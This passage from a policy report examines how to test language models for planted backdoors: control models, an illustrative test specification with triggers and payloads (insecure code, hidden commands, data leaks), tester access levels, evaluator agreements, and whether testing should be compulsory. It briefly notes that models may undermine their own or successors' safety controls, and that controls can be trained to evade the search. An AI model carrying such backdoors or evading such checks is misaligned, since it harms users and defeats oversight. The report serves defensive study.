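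A standards body could ask for new controls in each round and publish the old ones after a delay, so that researchers can learn from them. When researchers describe a new kind of attack, planters could start using it without waiting for a revision of the standard. Part of each set should come from trigger types that the planters never announce. The report would give a single detection rate for these, to show buyers how well the search finds unexpected triggers without revealing to attackers which type it missed.

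However, secrecy should not be the main defence. The planters should train some of the controls to evade the testers' methods, with full knowledge of how those methods work. If the search finds none of these controls, publishing the details would only confirm a weakness that a capable supplier could discover for itself.

### An illustrative specification for the Northgate model

The specification below applies these choices to the Northgate coding model. It is an illustration and does not come from any standards body. With present methods, a laboratory might qualify for trigger type A at best.

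| Element | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Testers shall look for harmful code or commands that the model produces only under particular conditions. |
| Attackers | An outside data poisoner, and a supplier who knows the published detection methods. The test does not cover insiders, but the developer shall confirm before release that the weights match the tested hash. |
| Version | The weights at the precision customers receive, with the standard system prompt and the tools for editing files and running commands. |
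| Trigger types | A: names and fixed phrases, including invented companies. B: dates and other facts about the setting. C: length, layout and tool format. D: two conditions that must hold together. |
| Payloads | Insecure code, measured with a vulnerability checker and a sample read by programmers. Hidden commands and data leaks, measured from logs of the agent's actions. |
| Planted controls | 46 models for each trigger type, 184 in all, each with a different trigger. In a quarter of them, the payload appears on only 10% to 50% of triggered inputs. Planters train another quarter to evade the search. |
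| Clean controls | 299 models with harmless fine-tuning of the same kind. |
| Source of controls | Half of each group are copies of the Northgate model and half are copies of other models with good provenance records. |
| Effort | The same automated search on every model, with one day of computing on a fixed set of chips and at most ten candidate triggers. |
| Testers' pass mark | At most one miss among the 46 models of a trigger type, which supports a detection rate of at least 90%. No flags among the 299 clean models. The clean result shall not cover a trigger type for which the testers fail. |
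| Model's pass mark | No candidate trigger raises the rate of any payload significantly in two separate samples of 500 prompts. |
| Flags | The developer shall remove any harmful behaviour that testers can reproduce, whatever its cause, and test again. Testers have 30 days to explain other flags, and the report shall list those that remain. |
| Report | All the details listed above, with exact triggers and prompts in a confidential annex. |
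| Permitted claim | "A search that found at least 45 of 46 planted backdoors of type A, and flagged none of 299 clean models, found no backdoor of that type in this version." |

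## Who should test, with what access, and whether it should be compulsory

The specification for the Northgate model assumes testers who can copy the weights, fine-tune the copies and run a day of computing on each one. Few of the organisations that handle a model could do all of that. Suppose a developer trains the Northgate model and publishes its weights on a hosting site. A software company downloads them, fine-tunes the model for business programming and sells access over the internet. Northgate Freight subscribes, and its programmers use the service to write the company's login pages. Northgate would suffer the harm from a backdoor, but it is in the worst position to look for one.

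### What each organisation in the chain can test

| Organisation | What it holds | Tests it can run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Training data, weights, saved checkpoints, staff records | All of them | The person who planted the backdoor may work there |
| Hosting site | The published files | Malware scans, hash checks, backdoor scanners that need only the files | No training data, and too many models to investigate closely |
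| Company that fine-tunes | The base weights, its own data and the new weights | Screening its own data, comparing the new weights with the base | A backdoor in the base model is in both versions |
| Company that deploys | Often only an interface, plus knowledge of its own business | Varied prompts, checks on the output in use | Cannot inspect the weights or be sure which model answered |

Kim and colleagues favour outside reviewers because a company that assesses its own system has a conflict of interest, though they note that outsiders may lack critical data. This trade-off is especially difficult for backdoors because the developer has the best evidence, but a dishonest employee could tamper with it. Outside testers can reduce that risk by getting the weights from the same source as customers, instead of accepting a file from the team under review.

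Hosting sites are well placed to check files but have mostly looked for ordinary malware. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, from the security company Trend Micro, cites a count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of the same site that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Neither count includes learned backdoors. A host that scanned a million clean models for backdoors with a 1% false-positive rate would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate. It would do better to start with the most downloaded models and publish the scan results beside them.

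The software company can read its own fine-tuning data and subtract the model's old weights from the new ones. If it had fine-tuned the model through a provider's interface, it would see neither set of weights. The provider would see the data but might not recognize harmful examples in it, because attackers have encoded such examples to pass a provider's automatic checks.

Northgate has access only to the interface. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences for models that people use over the internet and found that customers could adopt 20 without the provider's help, all of which work on top of the ordinary interface. The other 30, including every defence based on cryptography or secure hardware, need the provider to act.

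One of the 20 statistically compares a service's answers with those of a model run from the published weights. In 2024, researchers used it to test 31 services from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 did not match Meta's weights. With about ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected a distortion about three times in four. But it would pass a backdoored copy that behaved normally on the prompts used, and for a closed model it can show only that the service has changed.

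Northgate has one advantage over everyone else in the chain, because its programmers type the trigger every day. They could ask for the same login page 50 times with the company's name and 50 times with another name, then run a vulnerability checker on both sets. This would cost little and could expose a backdoor the developer would not think to look for. An attacker who wants to harm one customer needs a trigger that customer will use, so the customer's names, suppliers and file formats are good candidates to test. The test would not help against an attacker who plans to supply the trigger later, for example in an email that an agent reads.

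Each organisation should therefore test what it adds or knows best. The developer should screen the training data and keep the records, and an independent laboratory should search the finished model. The company that fine-tunes the model should test its changes, and the deployer should test the model with its own names and formats. Kim and colleagues offer a matrix for recording such duties, which lists each group's responsibilities at every stage from the first proposal to monitoring. They tried their framework on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing help, so the trials don't show how well it would work when separate companies pass a model between them.

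### Levels of access

The independent laboratory could do little more than Northgate could if the developer gave it access only through an interface. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. The table adds the backdoor tests each would allow.

| Access | What the tester can do | Backdoor tests it allows |
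|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Varied prompts, confirmation of a suspected trigger |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as activations or output probabilities | Some probes on activations |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model without copying its weights | Gradient search, Microsoft's scanner, comparison with a trusted model, planted controls |
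| White-box | Hold the weights | The same tests, on the tester's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Examine data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Screening of training data, checks on provenance |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test questions miss, including backdoors. They add that a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw.

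*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least black-box access, because answers to queries show how the system would behave, whatever its inner workings, and because the auditor can choose new inputs at will. For backdoors, this argument is compatible with the case for access to the internals. Such access helps testers find a candidate trigger, but they still have to send it to the model to show that it does harm.

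De facto white-box access is the most useful category for a nervous developer. It allows every technique on Casper and colleagues' list that full access does, except copying the weights, so testers could run Microsoft's scanner on the developer's own servers.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels that combine model access, information and time. AL1 gives evaluators queries and minimal information, AL2 gives them some internals and substantial information, and AL3 gives them full access and comprehensive information. The EU Code of Practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. On the paper's interpretation, AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to more innovative methods.

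Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they fit backdoors imperfectly. At AL2, testers can fine-tune the model on their own data, which is enough to make planted controls. But the information they get about the training data mainly covers how much of it concerns subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, and none of that would point to tampering. They can query the datasets under supervision only at AL3, for instance to find every training document that mentions Northgate Freight. A backdoor test would need the model access of AL2 or AL3 and the data access of AL3.

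Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. A contract should therefore list the permitted operations rather than rely on these labels.

Time is often the tightest limit. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The illustrative Northgate specification calls for a day of computing on each of 483 control models, so a laboratory with a week would need to run about 70 sets of chips at once. Longer access also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model before release, and the testers will have examined a version that nobody uses.

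### What testers get under voluntary agreements

In autumn 2026 the two best-known American developers gave outside evaluators far more access than a week of queries. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

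Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish. The right to publish would matter a great deal to a backdoor tester, because a developer has a commercial reason to keep such a finding quiet. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

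METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The last exclusion would rule out the simple check for architectural backdoors.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what they may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code and training data. That list covers nearly everything a backdoor search needs, but each assessor gets only what its own task requires.

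The tasks concern the model's own tendencies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six staff to spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo's work is the closest to backdoor testing, because a model that sabotaged its successor's training might plant a backdoor in it. None of the four assignments, as announced, is a search for a backdoor planted by a person.

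The restrictions would also make such a search harder. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, though not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI may also limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions. Apollo kept the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn that something was missing.

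Restricted contact with staff is a further problem. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee approaches Apollo's assessors without OpenAI's prior approval, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who suspects a colleague of altering the training data might be a backdoor investigation's best source, and this rule would discourage that person from speaking. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

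Even with generous access, an outside tester cannot yet say firmly whether a developer planted a backdoor in its own model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors have to take the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They wrote in January 2026, before either company had embedded assessors, but METR's access still depends on what Anthropic chooses to show it.

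### Secure ways to give more access

Developers have reason to be cautious about access. Zhou and colleagues cite researchers who recovered one layer of some OpenAI models for less than $20, using output probabilities that the public interface returned. Providers later restricted those features, though testers would also find them useful.

Other industries share secrets with inspectors under controls that would suit a backdoor test. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts, logs of every operation, limits on who sees what, and reading rooms on the company's premises. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run agreed programs on them. The testers would need a private workspace for their triggers and their models with planted backdoors, because a dishonest insider who could read the logs would learn what the search covers. The agreements announced so far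 protect the developer's secrets much more than the testers'.

Some newer techniques reduce how much a buyer has to trust the provider. Secure hardware can let a provider prove which software it is running while keeping the data private, so a provider could use it to show Northgate that the service runs the tested weights. Zhou and colleagues report that on recent Nvidia chips it slows most language-model queries by less than 7%. Cryptographic proofs of the same thing are much slower, taking up to 15 minutes each for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Both techniques need the provider's cooperation, so a buyer would have to ask for them in the contract.

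### When a result expires

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. For backdoors, the simplest assumption to check is that the model's hash still matches. But new tools or a new system prompt may change the model's behaviour without changing its hash.

| Change | What may happen to a backdoor | What to repeat |
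|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An old one may survive or weaken, and a new one may enter | Screening of the new data, comparison with the tested weights, a search |
| New adapter | The adapter may bring one | A search of the model and adapter together |
| Merging with another model | Either parent may pass one on, weakened or intact | A search of the merged model |
| Distillation | The new model may learn the payload if it appears in the training examples | Screening of the examples, a search of the new model |
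| Compression | One that was inactive may start to work | A search of the compressed version |
| New tools or system prompt | The trigger may become reachable, or the payload more harmful | Tests with the new configuration |

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning, whose effects on backdoors vary. Further training left the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors in place, weakened MetaBackdoor and removed some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Zhou and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in which even harmless fine-tuning weakened them. A company therefore cannot assume that its own training has removed a backdoor, or rely on tests that someone else ran before that training.

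Compression is risky because of the quantisation attack that NIST's taxonomy describes. The entries for merging and distillation follow from how those methods work. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so a clean test result for one doesn't show that the others are clean. Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's outputs. The backdoor has no obvious route into the new model if none of those outputs contains the payload, but a company that distils someone else's model can't be sure of that.

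Whoever changes a model should pay for the new test, which need not repeat all of the earlier one. A company that fine-tunes a tested model can compare the weights before and after and concentrate on the difference. If the base model was never tested, the fine-tuned model needs a full test.

A result should also expire even if the model has not changed. If researchers publish a type of trigger that the search would miss, or show how to evade the search, buyers should treat the old result as covering less than it did. A fixed limit, such as a year, would be crude, but it would stop a supplier from quoting a clean result indefinitely.

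### Signing models and recording their history

These rules work only if buyers can find out what happened to a model on its way to them. Trend Micro's proposal, the Model Artifact Trust Standard, would attach a record to each model. It builds on SPDX, an existing format for listing the components of software, and would contain:

- the sources and preparation of the training data
- the software and weights that the model depends on
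- hashes of the weights
- the history of fine-tuning, with dates and methods
- test results, including a summary of behaviour when triggers are present.

TrendAI also wants hosting sites to support digital signatures on models by default and to keep permanent logs of every upload and change. Unlike a hash alone, a signature ties the file to whoever holds the signing key. If an intruder used stolen credentials to replace a model's weights, customers would see that the developer's signature no longer matched, unless the intruder had also stolen the key.

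The fine-tuning history is the most valuable part. If someone finds a backdoor in a popular base model, every company that built on that model needs to know, and without these records many wouldn't realise they were affected. The test evidence is the weakest part because the proposal sets no test method or detection rate, so a developer could fill in the summary after trying a handful of possible trigger phrases. A signature doesn't show that a model is harmless either, since an attacker can also sign a backdoored model.

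Trend Micro also has a commercial interest in the proposal. The same article recommends the company's own security platform for detecting suspicious model behaviour, and the company would gain from rules that made buyers want such products. The article also defines a backdoor broadly enough to include malicious code in model files, which existing scanners can already find. These are reasons to discount its claims about detection, but not to reject hashes or lineage records. ETSI's standard already requires hashes.

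### Three positions on compulsion

One position is that general duties to test are enough, without prescribed methods. EU law comes close to this, since providers must test their models and manage risks but mostly choose how. The best argument for this position is that a named test would soon be out of date and would tell attackers what to evade, which is also a reason to leave methods out of ETSI's standard. A general duty covers a new kind of attack as soon as somebody discovers it. Brundage and colleagues want much stronger audits than the law now requires, but they also think auditors should be free to choose their methods and criteria. Google made a related argument when it lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

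**A backdoor test should be compulsory now, at least for high-stakes uses.** China's standard comes closest to requiring one, since it calls for regular inspection of models for backdoors, but the standard is only recommended. Developers have little incentive to test, because a backdoor that nobody finds costs them nothing and the people it harms usually can't test for it. A legal duty would create demand for better tests and give laboratories a reason to qualify as testers. Even an imperfect search would stop simple attacks and force attackers to use more elaborate triggers. Governments could begin with their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strictest for areas such as health and defence.

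One option is to secure and document the training chain first. Trend Micro's proposal leans towards this, as do Banerjee and Aarne, who want guidance on protecting AI systems from tampering. Access controls, signatures and data records are mature technology, and they also protect against theft and ordinary malware. They lower the chance that a backdoor exists, which can be more useful than a wider search. Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are immature. They oppose near-term mandates and would rather extend voluntary testing agreements and limit by law how much weight behavioural tests can carry.

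#### Cost

A compulsory search is the most expensive option if each developer has to qualify its own testers. The 483 controls in the Northgate specification would take 16 months on one set of chips. Shared laboratories could spread much of that cost, since half of the controls are copies of other models and could serve many customers. General duties shift work to buyers, each of whom has to find out what a supplier's testing covered.

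#### False reassurance

People could easily mistake passing a legally required test for a guarantee. Seth and Sankarapu argue that commercial speed, national competition and convenience push regulators to accept the evidence that is easiest to collect, and that later rules tend to copy the weak standard. They present this as a likely pattern, not a proven one. But the alternatives can also mislead. A developer that has only tried jailbreaks can truthfully describe its model as security-tested, and a signed model looks trustworthy whoever signed it. A compulsory protocol could at least set the wording of the claim a supplier may make.

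#### Open-weight developers

Requiring everyone who publishes weights to test them would be hardest on students and small companies, many of whom would stop publishing or move to a host in another country. They also do the most to make testing possible, because anyone can examine their models. It would be fairer to require testing from the company that uses a model for something dangerous. If a hospital or power company wanted to use the Northgate model in a critical system, it would pay a laboratory to search the model for backdoors. The original developer would only have to publish a hash, the name of the base model and a list of training sources. That is more than EU law now requires of most open-weight developers, but those who had kept notes could do it in an afternoon.

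#### Foreign models

National security claims tend to focus on Chinese models, where developers' documents are least useful because American and Chinese buyers can't verify records from each other's developers. Testing is more useful than documents when a buyer has reason to distrust the supplier. Because DeepSeek's weights are open, outsiders can run every test that doesn't need the training data, whereas Northgate could run almost none of them on a closed American model.

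A ban like the one Congress imposed on DeepSeek in defence systems is reasonable where the consequences are severe and alternatives exist. For other uses, governments should apply the same test protocol to domestic and foreign models and publish its detection and false-positive rates. Others could then check an accusation that a foreign model contains a backdoor. Without such checks, findings can remain ambiguous, as CrowdStrike's finding about Tibet has for a year.

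#### How far to compel

These considerations favour requiring disclosure before requiring developers to search for backdoors. A regulator could require every developer that already has legal testing duties to state whether it looked for backdoors, by what method, and how many planted backdoors the method found. A developer could lawfully answer that it did not look, and customers could act on that answer. This requirement would leave the choice of method open, as the defenders of general duties want, and would not certify anything. The measures to secure the training chain can proceed at the same time, because they do not depend on better tests.

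For high-stakes uses, a compulsory search for backdoors is justified once independent laboratories can pass a qualifying round for at least one type of trigger. Before then, nobody could show they had met a legal duty to find backdoors, and companies would probably respond to such a duty by producing paperwork. Meanwhile, buyers in those fields can limit what the model is allowed to do, check its output for known payloads and refuse suppliers that won't give testers access.
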